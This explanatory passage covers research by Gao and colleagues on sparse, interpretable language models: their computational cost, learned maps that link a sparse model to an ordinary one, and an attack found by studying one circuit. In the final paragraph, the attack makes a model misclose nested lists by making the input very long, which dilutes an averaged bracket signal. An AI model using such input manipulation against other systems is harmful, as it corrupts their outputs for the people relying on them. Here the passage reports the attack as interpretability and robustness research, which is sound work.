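The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same capability, both in training and in use. Gao and colleagues had difficulty scaling them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable. Part of the inefficiency comes from graphics chips, which do most of their arithmetic in units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. Scattered zeros prevent efficient use of these units, which on Nvidia's H100 chip have about 16 times the throughput of the more flexible units. Better software could make sparse models more efficient, but Gao and colleagues expect them never to match ordinary ones.

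They therefore also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. In one test, they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a string, then translated that change into the ordinary model's activations. The ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. This suggests that a sparse model could help explain an ordinary one without replacing it, although the results are preliminary.

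Gao and colleagues found an attack by studying one of their circuits, though they did not compare the robust accuracy of sparse and ordinary models. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. If each opening bracket counts as 1, two brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. The model can therefore be made to close a nested list with one bracket instead of two by making the list very long. The attack also worked on ordinary models of similar capability. It exploits the averaging rather than an overlap between features, so giving each feature its own dimension would not prevent it.
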